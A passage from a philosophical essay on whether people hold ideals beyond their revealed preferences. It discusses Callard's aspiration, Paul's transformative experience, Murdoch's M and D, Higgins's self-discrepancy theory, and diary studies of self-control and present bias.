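Jane's reason is hard to state. Saying that she listens because music is valuable would overstate her love of it, while saying that she wants a good grade would make her sound like Brad. Combining the two reasons would describe a music lover who is, oddly, taking a music appreciation class. Callard concludes that Jane has one reason with two sides, and calls it a proleptic reason. One side is what appeals to Jane now, such as the grade and her teacher's approval, and the other is the value of music, which she will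 fully grasp only if she succeeds. Jane knows that any reason she can give for the class today is incomplete, and treats it as a stand-in for a better one that she expects to understand later.

### Neither an old desire nor a whim

A woman who joins a gym to be healthier may come to enjoy exercise, but she is acting on a value she already has. Callard calls this self-cultivation. Callard says much the same about the philosopher Jean Hampton's example of an investment banker who left Wall Street for clown school. He had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager, so he had to stand up to other people but had very little to learn. Jane, unlike the banker, has no early love of music to go back to.

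Jane's goal also differs from an ordinary goal that is merely vague. A man who wants an entertaining evening but hasn't decided what to do still knows why he is finishing his work this afternoon. Jane doesn't really know why she is taking the class, so she is also unsure why she is buying a bus pass to get there.

Someone trying to learn to value music has not picked it at random. Callard imagines a man who happens to be in Osaka, where the food is exceptional, and becomes curious about it. Luck explains his first good meal but not the years he spends learning to tell fine flavours apart. Callard thinks he has an inkling of a value, can tell that his grasp of it is incomplete, and works to improve it.

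Callard differs here from Watson, who identified ideals with judgements of worth. A feminist might conclude that her principles commit her to a kind of activism for which she feels no enthusiasm. Callard says that this woman has changed her mind about what she ought to value but still doesn't value it, because valuing something involves feelings and motives that a judgement can't produce by itself. Ruth may already have made the judgement, and she becomes an aspirant when she starts working to acquire those feelings and motives.

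### Choosing a life one can't yet imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul has raised a problem for anyone who wants to make such changes rationally. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, discusses people who decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. Ordinary decision theory tells them to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

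EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Suppose Mira thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of loving parenthood and a 30 per cent chance of hating it. She values a childless life at 50 and a miserable parenthood at 10. If she values a happy parenthood at 80, having a child has an expected value of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59, so she should have one. If she values a happy parenthood at 60, the expected value is only 45, so she shouldn't.

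Paul thinks Mira can't know which number is right. Paul compares people in Mira's position to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary leaves the room, she can't know what it is like to see red, so she can't know how much she will enjoy it or fear it. More cautious decision rules don't help. If Mira wants to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, she still needs to know how bad each option's worst outcome would be.

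Having a child may also change what Mira cares about. She now values her career and her lazy weekends, but as a mother she might gladly give up both, and the theory doesn't specify whether she should use her present values or her later ones.

Critics think Paul exaggerates how little people know. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that an unfamiliar experience is usually similar enough to familiar ones for people to estimate how desirable they would find it. They give the example of a mystery box, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe, and looking seems perfectly rational. Paul replies that someone who relies on other people's verdicts is no longer choosing by what the experience would be like for her. A woman who had always longed for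 children would have to ignore her own feelings and stay childless if statistics showed that parents were on average less happy.

Paul suggests that people can instead choose by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. Callard objects that this gives no way to rank one discovery above another. A man choosing between a monastery and the navy, for example, would learn something about himself in either.

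Her own answer is that people rarely make such a change through a single decision. Thomason explains in a review of *Aspiration* that people who become parents have usually spent a long time imagining it and watching how other people's children behave, so the decision to go ahead is one step in a longer process. Similarly, Jane never has to assign a numerical value to life as a music lover. Each time, she decides only whether to sit through another symphony, and what she hears may improve her idea of what she is trying to appreciate.

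This works well for music, which people can try in small amounts. It works less well for parenthood, which they cannot try that way, or for someone deaf from birth who is considering an implant and has no partial experience of hearing to build on. Callard explains why it can be reasonable for Mira to go ahead with an incomplete idea of what she is choosing. But she could have an equally incomplete idea of many other lives, and she still has to decide which to pursue.

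### A change that no choice reveals

Unlike Jane, who pays for the class and turns up, the woman in an example by the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch leaves no record of her efforts. *The Case of M and D in Context* (Jamieson, 2020) sets out the example, which comes from Murdoch's essay "The Idea of Perfection". A woman, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, silly and vulgar, but always treats her beautifully. In time M begins to worry that she is being snobbish and narrow-minded, so she looks at D again and comes to see her as "not undignified but spontaneous, not noisy but gay". M has no new information about D and isn't deceiving herself, and she treats D exactly as she did before.

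An observer who recorded every lunch and birthday present would find no difference between the earlier and later years. According to Jamieson, Murdoch was arguing against the behaviourist belief that thoughts and wishes matter morally only if they show up in what people do. It seems obvious that M has learned something and that it matters, so Murdoch thinks the belief must be wrong.

The example is a harder problem for anyone who relies on revealed preference than Ruth's clicks are. Ruth fails to act on her ideal, so a sceptic can say that she doesn't really hold it. M pursues hers and succeeds, yet her choices are the same throughout.

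A sceptic could answer that M would now choose differently in other circumstances. If her son asked whether he should leave his wife, M might once have hesitated and might now say no immediately. This is plausible, so an observer might detect the change through conditional revealed preference. But he would have to know which question to ask, and he could not learn that from M's past conduct, so he would do better to ask her what she thinks of D.

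Even if M had always valued fairness, she was trying to meet that standard before she knew what it required of her. Murdoch thinks people's understanding of such values deepens with experience, so that someone of forty has a different idea of love from the one she had at twenty. M also couldn't know in advance what a fair view of D would be, because she might have looked again and found that D really was vulgar.

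### A self that is always further on

The American philosopher Stanley Cavell was less impressed by M's change. Jamieson quotes him as saying that M has overcome her snobbery in one case but has not come to see herself, or what is possible in her world, in a new light. Jamieson replies that, in the context of Murdoch's other work, M's change also involves humility and a better grasp of her own moral vocabulary.

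Cavell found what he called moral perfectionism in the essays of Ralph Waldo Emerson. In "History" (1841), Emerson wrote that each reader of a description of a wise man recognises in it his own "unattained but attainable self". Cavell's perfectionism has no final, perfect state. He held that every self a person reaches has another beyond it, so she can always be dissatisfied with who she is.

His example of a real transformation is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. When she leaves her husband, he tells her that she is first of all a wife and mother. She answers that she is first of all a human being, or at least must try to become one. She doesn't know what that will involve, but she says she can't find out by staying.

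Emerson's further self is quite unlike the fully informed self of the idealising subjectivists, which has nothing left to learn. His account also differs a little from Callard's, in which Jane can achieve her aim by coming to love music, although she may well aspire to something else afterwards.

People often approach a self like this by imitation. In *Motivation by Ideal* (2002), the philosopher David Velleman compared acting on an ideal to make-believe, in which a person imagines being someone else and behaves as they would. Tom, who would like to stop wanting cigarettes, could act the part of a non-smoker and say "No thanks, I don't smoke" when a friend offers him one. It isn't true yet, but it may become true if he keeps acting this way. Velleman thought imitation was often rational but could also lead people to act irrationally. The angry squash player, for instance, would be unwise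 to imitate a gracious loser before he had calmed down.

Callard makes a similar point about Jane, who goes to concerts as music lovers do but, unlike them, is imitating others. Jane is partly focused on whether she is paying attention. Similarly, someone trying to become kind may worry so much about her progress that she hardly notices the person she has just hurt. Callard accepts that aspirants are more preoccupied with themselves than they should be.

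In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2022) turn this kind of rehearsal into a theory of how preferences form. They wanted to know which preferences a government may rely on when it nudges people, for example by moving the sweets in a cafeteria out of easy reach. In their example, a man would like to be an astronaut, so he joins a gymnastics club and takes a course in astrochemistry. He loves the course but keeps finding excuses to skip the gym. If this depresses him, being an astronaut may be the right ideal for him, and he should perhaps try swimming instead of gymnastics. If he doesn't mind, he should consider another ideal, such as doing research on the ground. After many rounds of choosing, noticing how he feels and adjusting, he should have what Fabian and Dold call agentic preferences, which are stable, fit together and are easy to act on.

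They compare the ideal self to Callard's aspirant self, but their advice about boredom differs from hers. If the would-be astronaut finds mathematics boring, they expect him to give up on space. Callard regards Jane's boredom with symphonies as a normal part of learning to appreciate them. Both may be right about different people, and it is hard to tell early on whether a bored beginner is more like the would-be astronaut or Jane.

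Neither of Ruth's reading habits would pass Fabian and Dold's tests. She reads gossip often, automatically and without effort, which counts in that habit's favour, but she regrets it, and they treat regret as a sign that a preference isn't yet agentic. Reading about housing fits her picture of herself but takes willpower, which they also count against it. Their tests suit people who have finished changing, so someone who is still changing may have no preference that an official could safely act on.

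### Whether she wanted it all along

The main objection to Callard is that Jane already wants to become a music lover. If so, she is pursuing nothing beyond what she wants.

Katsafanas develops this objection from his own experience. He once detested running but wished he enjoyed it. He already liked being outside, clearing his head and having a challenge, which gave him enough reason to start. Running became easier, and he began to notice other things he liked about it, such as feeling in control of his fatigue. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, although they changed, and he thinks the same is true of Jane.

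Callard argues that Jane's present desire for music can explain why she would try to satisfy it, but not why she would try to make it stronger. Someone with a mild liking for marzipan eats a piece now and then but doesn't try to like it more. Katsafanas replies that people hardly ever act on one desire alone, so Jane's other desires can explain why she tries to strengthen this one. For instance, she may respect people who love music and want to understand what they hear in it. He also denies that a reason with two sides is special. A good athlete wants to win, but only against opponents who might beat him, and we can understand this without a new theory of reasons.

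He is probably right that ordinary desires can get Jane to the concert hall, but it is less clear that they determine what she is trying to get there. If she took a pill that made her delight in any orchestral sound, including the players tuning up, she would enjoy concerts as much as any music lover does. She might well refuse the pill, though, because she wants to enjoy what is good in the music and can't yet say what that is. Callard contrasts aspirants with patients, who may not know how to get well but are certain they want a cure, whereas Jane can't be sure that she wants to value music until she values it.

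A sceptic can describe Jane as wanting whatever is good in music, and in that broad sense her goal is one of her present desires. But an observer with a complete list of her desires couldn't work out what she will care about in ten years without also knowing about the music. Aspirants can therefore aim at something that their present desires lead them towards but don't specify. This is a weaker claim than Callard's, though stronger than her critics usually accept.

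Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Callard's aspirants don't actually desire what they pursue and only respect it intellectually. Many people who take up music do so because they heard something they liked and wanted more of it. They are closer to the runner than to a student pinching herself awake, and Callard allows for them, since she says aspirants often partly appreciate a value and want to appreciate it more.

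### Where a new value could come from

Callard also takes up an older doubt about whether people can create themselves, which she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Jane will come to love music because she already values being cultured and thinks that cultured people love music, she has only worked out what her old values required. If her love of music doesn't follow from values she already has, it came to her by luck or from outside, and she didn't create it. The same question applies to how she came to value being cultured, and to whatever value led to that, all the way back to her infancy, when she was in no position to create anything.

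Callard replies that the problem arises only if the earlier self has to set the standard for the later one, and she thinks the later self sets it. Jane looks up to her future self, rather than approving her in advance, and hopes that her future self will approve of what she is doing now. The new value is connected to the old Jane because her efforts make sense in light of it, even though it doesn't follow from what she valued then.

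Callard accepts that Jane's present desires may cause everything she does, so her view doesn't require the future to cause the past. She says only that Jane's later self provides the standard for judging those desires. Her dispute with Katsafanas is therefore narrower than it looks. Both can be right, because his claim is about what motivates Jane and hers is about how to tell whether Jane is succeeding.

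However, more than one later self could provide such a standard. If Jane joined a sect and ended up despising music, she would look back and think her first steps towards the sect made sense. Callard describes aspiration as a kind of learning, and learning normally implies that there is something to get right. Someone who believes in objective values can say that music is worth loving and the sect isn't. Callard considers whether the value of music, rather than the future Jane, might guide her, and answers that pinching oneself awake counts as a response to that value only because it leads to real appreciation. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why loving music should count as the result of successful learning and loving the sect should not.

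People also give up. If Jane drops the class in week six, the Jane who loves music never exists and can't set a standard for anyone. But whether Jane had a good reason to attend in week two surely doesn't depend on whether she finished. Callard could appeal to the person Jane would have become if she had carried on. But Callard would then be relying on a hypothetical self, as idealising subjectivists do, and would have to say which of Jane's many possible selves she meant.

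## Whether dissatisfaction proves that an ideal is held

Ruth wishes she read careful reporting, Tom wishes he didn't want cigarettes, and Jane wishes she could hear what music lovers hear in a symphony. Many people would take these wishes as proof that all three have ideals. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People are dissatisfied with themselves.
2. To be dissatisfied with herself, a person must have a standard that she falls short of.
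3. That standard is not among the preferences that her choices reveal.
4. Therefore, people hold ideals that go beyond the preferences their choices reveal.

Hardly anyone disputes that people are dissatisfied with themselves, but it is less obvious that dissatisfaction requires a standard, or that the standard must be missing from their choices. Even a standard that is missing from someone's choices may not be an ideal beyond what they want, because it may only be a desire that stronger desires outweighed.

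### Equal sticks and a more perfect being

In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates uses a similar argument to show that the soul existed before birth. Two sticks may look equal in one respect and unequal in another, but equality itself never looks unequal, so the sticks fall short of it. Socrates claims that anyone who thinks one thing is aiming to be like another but falls short must already know the other. He concludes that people knew equality before they first saw equal things, and that seeing the sticks only reminds them of it, as a lyre reminds a lover of the boy who owns it.

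On this view, Ruth could not notice that she was impatient unless she already knew what perfect patience was. But she may have noticed first that she was less patient on some evenings than on others, and only then begun to picture someone who was always patient. A carpenter can form the idea of a perfect joint in the same way. He sees that one joint fits more closely than another, planes the wood until it fits more closely still, and then imagines a joint with no gap.

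Descartes applied the argument to himself. In the Third Meditation (*Meditations III-IV*), he asks how he could understand that he doubts and lacks things "unless there were some idea in me of a more perfect being". He recognises his defects by comparing himself with that being. He forms the idea of darkness by negating light, but he denies that he could have formed the idea of a more perfect being by negating his own limits. He holds that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the idea represents. Since he is finite, he concludes that only God could have given him the idea of an infinite being.

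According to *Descartes & the Idea of an Infinite Being*, Descartes seems in another passage only to report that he has the idea of an infinite being. That would not persuade a reader who looked for the idea in her own mind and didn't find it. His remark about defects might persuade her, because it implies that anyone who knows she is imperfect has the idea, whether or not she has noticed. People who argue from dissatisfaction to ideals hope to persuade a sceptic like Caplan in the same way, by showing him that he can't regret anything about himself without having an ideal of his own.

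Descartes can recognise a defect in himself by comparing himself with someone who is better in only one respect. If he doesn't know Greek, he can see what he lacks by thinking of a neighbour who does, even if that neighbour is a worse mathematician. He would need a further argument to get from the idea of this neighbour to the idea of someone who lacks nothing.

### Better without best

Sen makes this point at length about justice in *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?* (included in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*). He criticises philosophers who begin by describing a perfectly just society, because he thinks nobody needs such a description to judge that one arrangement is more just than another. A person can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without any idea of the perfect picture, and can find out whether Kanchenjunga is higher than Mont Blanc without knowing that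 Everest is higher than both.

Sen adds that a picture of the best would not be enough to rank everything else. Someone who thinks the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting has not said whether she prefers Van Gogh or Gauguin. Things can fall short of the best in several ways, and she still has to decide how much each shortfall matters. Suppose Ruth's ideal reader is patient, sceptical and well informed. If Ruth has time to become either more patient or more sceptical, she can't tell from her picture of this reader which would be the greater improvement.

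A person's comparisons may not produce a single best option either. Sen describes three children who want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no other toys, and the third made it. Each has a serious claim, and people may be unable to rank the claims even after careful thought, yet still agree that chronic hunger is unjust. Similarly, Ruth may have no single ideal self because she can't decide whether she would rather be bold or gentle, but still be sure that she would like to be less easily bored.

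In a talk called *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen quotes a letter in which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that he wished he "were better and smarter", and added that the two were the same thing. Sen wonders whether Wittgenstein meant that people are often cruel because they don't think clearly. Wittgenstein could have wished to be better and smarter without picturing a perfectly good and clever version of himself.

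In *Sen on Justice and Rights*, Kamm observes that Sen does without ideals both in his theory and in his practical recommendations. Even if we can judge without an ideal, we might not be able to plan without one. *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) argues that we need a theory of full justice to guide choices such as whether to sacrifice one generation so that later ones can live in a more just society. Jane faces a small version of this problem when she sits through symphonies that bore her. She could hardly justify the boredom without some idea of what it would lead to. But she only has to believe that she will end up better off than she is now, and she may have no idea what the best possible listener is like.

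Sen's argument therefore defeats the version of the second premise that Plato and Descartes relied on, in which a person who sees her own faults must have an idea of perfection. It does not show that Ruth lacks an ideal self, since an ideal self is only the person she would like to be, who could be the present Ruth with a slightly longer attention span. But a standard this modest is hard to distinguish from an ordinary desire. A man with £50 who would rather have £60 can think of something better than what he has, but nobody would say that he has an ideal.

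### Other reasons to wish one were different

The third premise, that the standard isn't among a person's revealed preferences, is not true of everyone. A diner who books a vegetarian restaurant so that she won't order a burger reveals her standard by that choice, as do people who use commitment devices. If a person's choices reveal no such standard, her dissatisfaction may still have a simpler cause than an ideal.

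Ruth's dissatisfaction may just come from conflicting desires. If she wants to be both amused and well informed but has time for only one, she will miss something whatever she reads. She should then sometimes wish she had read the gossip on evenings when she reads the housing report, and wish it more often the more she likes gossip. But if she never wishes on those evenings that she were the sort of person who preferred gossip, the conflict doesn't fully explain her wish to be someone who prefers the report. A conflict caused by lack of time should also disappear on a free Sunday, when she can read both. If she reads everything and still wishes the housing report had interested her, she wants something about herself to change. That is a desire about her own desires, which is what Frankfurt took an ideal to be, even if one could also call it an ordinary desire.

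People also say they wish they were different when something has gone badly. Suppose the housing report mentions a rent increase, and Ruth misses the deadline to object because she didn't read it. "I wish I were someone who read these things" might then mean only that she wishes she had the money. Lapses that did no harm are a better test. A driver who glances at his phone and hits a cyclist will wish he had been more careful. If he gets home safely instead, he has no bad outcome to regret, so any shame he feels that evening probably comes from a standard he has for how he drives. Ruth's gossip rarely harms her, so regret about outcomes is a poor explanation of her wish to be different.

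Fear of disapproval is a more serious alternative explanation, and some sceptics think it accounts for most talk of ideals. An observer could test this by checking whether Ruth's wish changes with her company. If she spent a month with friends who thought newspapers were a waste of time, and began to wish she read them less, she would seem to want approval more than knowledge. But fear of disapproval can also keep people from pursuing an ideal. In Medical Xpress (2018), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gives the example of a person who wants to learn to sing but can't bear to let anyone hear how bad she is. She could avoid the embarrassment by never singing, so her fear doesn't explain why she wants to learn.

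Ruth may also feel dissatisfied because a colleague knows more than she does. If she cares only about the comparison, she should be as pleased to hear that her colleague has stopped reading the news as she would be to start reading it herself. If she has an ideal, her colleague's giving up would bring her no closer to it. This test concerns why the wish persists, not how it began. People often get their ideals from those they envy, so a wish that starts as jealousy may become an ideal.

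Finally, some people are restless whatever they achieve. The best test is to ask someone beforehand what would satisfy him, then wait until he gets it. Suppose a runner says he will be happy once he finishes a marathon in under four hours, but he is dissatisfied again by the morning after he does it. If he held an ideal of himself as a runner, reaching it should please him for a while, at least where running is concerned. Cavell's perfectionists are never finished either, but each self they aim at grows out of the last one. If the runner starts complaining about his kitchen and then his job, he probably has a restless temperament and would have complained about something else if he had never run.

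Several of these explanations may be true of the same person. Ruth could envy her colleague, fear looking ignorant and also have an ideal. Removing the colleague would then reduce her dissatisfaction but not end it, and an observer would learn most from the dissatisfaction that remained.

### Actual, ideal and ought selves

Psychologists have tried to measure how far people fall short of their own standards. Higgins (1987), in *Self-Discrepancy*, distinguishes three pictures a person can have of herself. The actual self is the set of traits she is thought to have, the ideal self is the set she would ideally have, and the ought self is the set she has a duty to have. Each picture can come from her own point of view or from that of someone important to her, such as her mother. For example, a woman who hopes for a career while her family believes she ought to be a housewife has an ideal that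 conflicts with her family's "ought".

Higgins and his colleagues asked undergraduates to list up to ten traits for each of these selves. They compared two lists by subtracting the number of matches from the number of mismatches. Suppose Ruth describes herself as impatient, lazy and funny, and her ideal self as patient, hard-working, funny and well informed. "Patient" and "hard-working" are mismatches and "funny" is a match, so her score is 2 − 1 = 1. "Well informed" has no counterpart in her description of herself, so it doesn't count, although it may be the trait she cares about most.

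Higgins expected different gaps to go with different feelings. Someone who falls short of her own ideals should feel disappointed, because she lacks something good that she hoped for. Someone who doesn't do what others think is her duty should feel afraid, because she expects punishment. When he reanalysed data from a 1985 study to isolate the effect of each gap, the results supported most of his predictions fairly well, but not the one about guilt.

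| Standard the student fell short of | Feelings Higgins predicted | What went with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Her own ideals | Disappointment, dissatisfaction | Disappointment, dissatisfaction, feeling less effective |
| Another person's ideals for her | Shame, embarrassment | Less pride, loneliness, feeling blue |
| Another person's view of her duties | Fear, feeling threatened | Panic, sudden fear, shame |
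| Her own view of her duties | Guilt, self-contempt | Feelings of worthlessness, but less guilt |

Higgins suggested that people who feel truly guilty may avoid admitting it. That is possible, but he proposed it after seeing the result, and a second study found a similar reversal. In that study, Strauman and Higgins had students list their traits and, about two months later, measured their feelings. Gaps between the actual self and the student's own ideals correlated at 0.30 with disappointment, after allowing for the other gaps and feelings, and almost not at all with fear. Gaps between the actual self and other people's view of the student's duties correlated at 0.35 with fear and almost not at all with disappointment. These correlations are modest, since one of 0.30 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation.

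Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the finer distinctions. June Tangney and colleagues tested the predictions about shame and guilt in 1998 and found that shame was associated with every kind of gap they measured, and guilt with none. Higgins replied in 1999 that each kind of gap should produce its own feeling only under certain conditions, such as when the gap is large and the person is thinking about it. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. The argument from dissatisfaction depends less on these emotional details than on the broader finding that people who fall short of the standards they list tend to feel worse, which Tangney's results support.

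Higgins also describes experiments designed to show that the gaps cause the feelings. In one, students who fell far short of both their ideals and their duties described the person that they and their parents would ideally like them to be. Their dejection rose by 3.2 points, while their agitation fell slightly. When other students with large gaps described their duties instead, their agitation rose by 5.1 points and their dejection by only 0.9. Among students with small gaps, thinking about ideals slightly reduced dejection. This is good evidence that thinking about ideals can make people unhappy. But the students described their own hopes and their parents' hopes together, so nobody can tell which upset them.

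In another experiment, students finished sentences such as "A friendly person is ...". Some were given words for standards they fell short of, taken from lists they had written at least four weeks earlier. Students who fell short mainly of their ideals spoke for an average of 1.31 seconds after these words and 1.59 seconds after unrelated ones, and their mood became more dejected. Students who fell short mainly of their duties spoke for longer after words from their own lists and became more agitated. When the researchers gave the same words to students who had not listed them as standards, their speaking times hardly changed. Since the task didn't ask anyone to talk about themselves, these results are hard to explain as an attempt to look good.

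Feelings of falling short could still reflect an old fear of disapproval. Higgins asks why people who suffer from these feelings don't simply lower their standards, and suggests that many learned the standards as children in order to keep their parents' love. In Strauman and Higgins's study, the size of students' ideal gap and how far they had felt that love depended on meeting their parents' ideals together accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in scores on a standard depression questionnaire. This doesn't prove the suggestion, because depressed students may remember their parents as colder than they were. But if it is right, Ruth could still want her father's approval when she is alone in her flat, so testing whether her wish survives in private would not reveal that motive. She would have to ask herself whether she still thought the standard was good once she knew where it came from.

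Higgins's theory also counts against the claim that all dissatisfaction with oneself implies an ideal. He thinks some people may hold themselves only to duties. Such a person could be miserable about breaking a promise without picturing anyone she would like to be. Higgins also discusses the psychologist William Swann, who holds that people are distressed by feedback that contradicts their view of themselves, even when the feedback is more flattering. A man who is sure he is dull may be upset to hear that he is witty, though he has not fallen short of anything.

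### The regrets that last

The case for ideals would be stronger if people's deepest regrets were mostly about who they had failed to become. Davidai and Gilovich (2018), in *The ideal road not taken*, studied this using Higgins's distinction between the ideal self and the ought self. Across six studies, people's most enduring regrets came more often from falling short of the ideal self. When asked which kind of regret they had more often, 72 per cent chose regrets about the ideal self and 28 per cent chose those about the ought self.

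Part of the difference comes from what people do about their regrets. Davidai and Gilovich found that people act sooner to cope with failures in their duties than with failures to live up to their hopes. Someone who forgets her sister's birthday can ring the next day to apologise, but someone who never learned to sing may put it off for thirty years. Her regret lasts because she has done nothing about it, even if she cares no more about singing than about her sister. The 72 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much people's ideals matter to them compared with their duties.

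*The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994) supports a similar caution. Using telephone surveys, questionnaires and interviews, Gilovich and Medvec found that actions cause more regret in the short term, but that people's biggest regrets in the long run tend to be about things they failed to do. Many unfulfilled ideals are things people never did, so ideals may seem to have a special power partly because regrets about inaction last.

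The two percentages also add up to 100, so the question left no room for regrets that concern neither ideals nor duties. A man who wishes he had bought a house in 1995 may just want the money. He would probably class this regret under hopes, because he had no duty to buy a house. A woman who regrets never living in Lisbon might do the same, and only further questions could show whether she had pictured herself as an adventurous person or just likes the food and sunshine. The figure of 72 per cent is best read as showing that more people's regrets are about hopes than about duties, not that 72 per cent of people hold ideals beyond their desires.

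People may also differ in which self matters more to them. In The Psychologist, Gilovich and Davidai suggest that those who care most about their ought self should think carefully before taking an opportunity, while those guided by their ideal self may be happier if they take it. This fits Higgins's view that people have different standards, and is another reason not to infer from one person's regrets that everyone has an ideal.

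### Wishing for more than a human life

Descartes complained of doubting and lacking things, which all people do. In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), Nick Bostrom lists human limits that people might want to overcome, including limits on lifespan, intellectual capacity, physical ability, the range of the senses, mood, energy and self-control.

Dissatisfaction with human limits such as mortality is easier to separate from some of the rival explanations. Nobody looks down on Ruth for being mortal, and nobody lives for centuries, so she has no one to envy for a much longer life.

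But her wish to live for ever may be only an unmet desire, like a wish for another week in Portugal, even though it goes beyond anything her choices could reveal. Being impossible to satisfy doesn't make a desire an ideal.

One way to test whether a dissatisfied person holds an ideal is to offer a substitute. A man who wishes he had a perfect memory might be content with a device that found any name or date he asked for, in which case he wanted the information. If he said that he wanted to remember his daughter's first words himself, the device would not be enough, but he might still be wishing for an experience rather than imagining a better version of himself. The wish for more self-control comes closest to an ideal of the self, because someone who has it usually wants some of her desires to prevail over others.

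Bostrom also suggests, more boldly, that there may be things worth valuing that humans can't appreciate with their present abilities. He compares people to chimpanzees, which can't understand human ambitions or philosophy. Drawing on Lewis's theory of value, he suggests that a person might have values she can't yet recognise. But these would be idealised preferences, which she could have without holding any ideal today. A chimpanzee isn't unhappy about its ignorance of philosophy, and if humans are missing something equally far beyond them, it can't be the standard by which they now judge themselves inadequate.

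## Whether people act on their ideals

Ruth would give something up by putting down the divorce story, and so would Tom by signing a contract that fined him for smoking. If people didn't mean what they say about their ideals, they should rarely make sacrifices like these, at least when nobody is watching.

### Desires that people resist

For *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave BlackBerrys to 205 people, mostly students, in and around Würzburg, Germany. The devices beeped seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants said whether they had felt a desire in the past half hour, such as to eat, sleep or smoke. If they had, they rated its strength and how far it conflicted with their goals. They also said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it, even a little.

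Participants reported 7,827 desires, 47 per cent of which conflicted at least mildly with a goal. They tried to resist 42 per cent of all their desires. On average, they acted on about 17 per cent of the desires they tried to resist and about 70 per cent of the others. They tried to resist strong desires about as often as weak ones, so they weren't just resisting the ones that were easy to ignore.

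Hanson would expect resistance to depend on who is watching, and conflicts were more likely to lead to resistance when other people were present. But people who were alone still acted on only 26 per cent of the desires they resisted, compared with 82 per cent of those they didn't. Participants knew that psychologists would read their answers, so some may have exaggerated their efforts, but it would be odd to pretend to struggle seven times a day for a week.

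Alcohol made resistance much less effective. Trying to resist a desire usually reduced the chance of acting on it by about 50 percentage points, but by only 11 when people were very drunk. They also reported more conflict than when they were sober. Participants were rarely that drunk, so these figures are rough, but they suggest people can keep a goal while losing much of their ability to act on it.

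Delaney and Lades (2017), in *Present Bias and Everyday Self-Control Failures*, used a diary instead of a beeper. They asked 142 people to divide the previous day into episodes and recall what they had wanted in each one. Of the 2,059 desires participants recalled, 1,423 conflicted with their goals, aspirations or plans.

| What people did | Desires that conflicted with a goal | Desires that didn't |
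|---|---|---|
| Tried to resist and succeeded | 512 | 116 |
| Tried to resist and gave in | 286 | 28 |
| Didn't resist and acted on the desire | 487 | 395 |
| Didn't resist but didn't act on it either | 138 | 97 |
| Total | 1,423 | 636 |

People acted on 773 of the conflicting desires, and in 63 per cent of those cases they hadn't tried to stop themselves. This gives the sceptic some support, because someone who sees a conflict and makes no effort may not care much about the goal. But many of the conflicts may have been slight, since Delaney and Lades counted any score above the lowest on a seven-point scale as a conflict. People may also think an occasional lapse does no harm, or act before they have had time to resist.

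When people resist a desire and then give in, they seem to enjoy it less. Lades and Delaney (2024), in *Self-control failures, as judged by themselves*, collected 3,676 desires from 248 people by the same method. People gave in after trying to resist in 531 cases, about 14 per cent of the total. They had particular trouble with media such as social networks, acting on 110 of the 144 desires they tried to resist.

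Lades and Delaney also asked how people had felt during each episode. When people acted on a desire for leisure without resisting it, they rated their happiness and enjoyment at 4.68 on a scale from 0 to 6. When they had tried to resist it first, they rated them at 3.58. Guilt could explain the difference, but so could circumstances, since people may resist leisure mostly on days when they have an unpleasant deadline. Either way, people who give in after a struggle don't seem to be simply enjoying what they wanted all along.

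Struggle is also a poor measure of how well people live up to their goals. In Würzburg, people who scored high on a test of self-control reported weaker desires and less conflict than others, and resisted their desires less often. *Beyond Resistance* (2026) describes the same pattern. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that such people arrange their lives to avoid temptation. If Ruth deleted the app and subscribed to a newspaper, she would have no evening struggles to report, but she would be acting on her ideal more than she does now.

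However, a goal need not be an ideal of oneself. A student who stays awake to revise may want to pass the exam but have no ideal of herself as a more disciplined person. These studies show that people often restrain one desire for the sake of something else they care about, but not whether this other concern is an ideal of themselves or another ordinary desire.

### Plans that look worse on the day

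Many people plan to live up to an ideal and then put it off. On Sunday, Ruth planned to read the housing report, but on Wednesday she clicked on the divorce story because she gave anything later only half as much weight as the present. Economists call this present bias.

Suppose Tom has the same bias and would like to be fit. A swim takes 6 units of effort and brings him 10 units of benefit the next day. The swim is worth +2 to him the evening before, so he packs his bag, but −1 in the morning, so he stays at home.

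If the benefit is 10, Tom will plan any swim that takes less than 10 units of effort, but he will go only if it takes less than 5. He will plan the swims in between but won't take them. A fine of just over 1 unit, payable as soon as he decided to stay at home, would be enough to get him to the pool. He should be glad to agree to it the evening before.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998) found a similar reversal in *Predicting Hunger*, when they asked workers to choose a snack for the following week. Among people who chose just after lunch and were due to get the snack at the same time of day, 26 per cent chose something unhealthy. When the researchers let them choose again a week later, 70 per cent did. Those who switched from an apple to a chocolate bar may have sincerely wanted to eat the apple the following week, but wanted chocolate when the day came.

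Present bias can therefore explain why people fail to do what they planned without assuming that they have any ideal. But it is less clear that present bias causes most everyday lapses. Delaney and Lades had participants choose repeatedly between a smaller payment sooner and £16 later, and paid one of each person's choices in gift certificates. On average, participants cut the value of any delayed payment by about 6 per cent, on top of the usual discount for each month of waiting. Those who cut it more reported no more lapses than anyone else.

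Delaney and Lades suggest that cravings in the moment may matter more than the kind of impatience measured by choices about gift certificates, which fits the findings about alcohol. But these choices are a poor measure of impatience for something like a cigarette, because someone who receives a gift certificate today can spend it next month. Their estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect of impatience.

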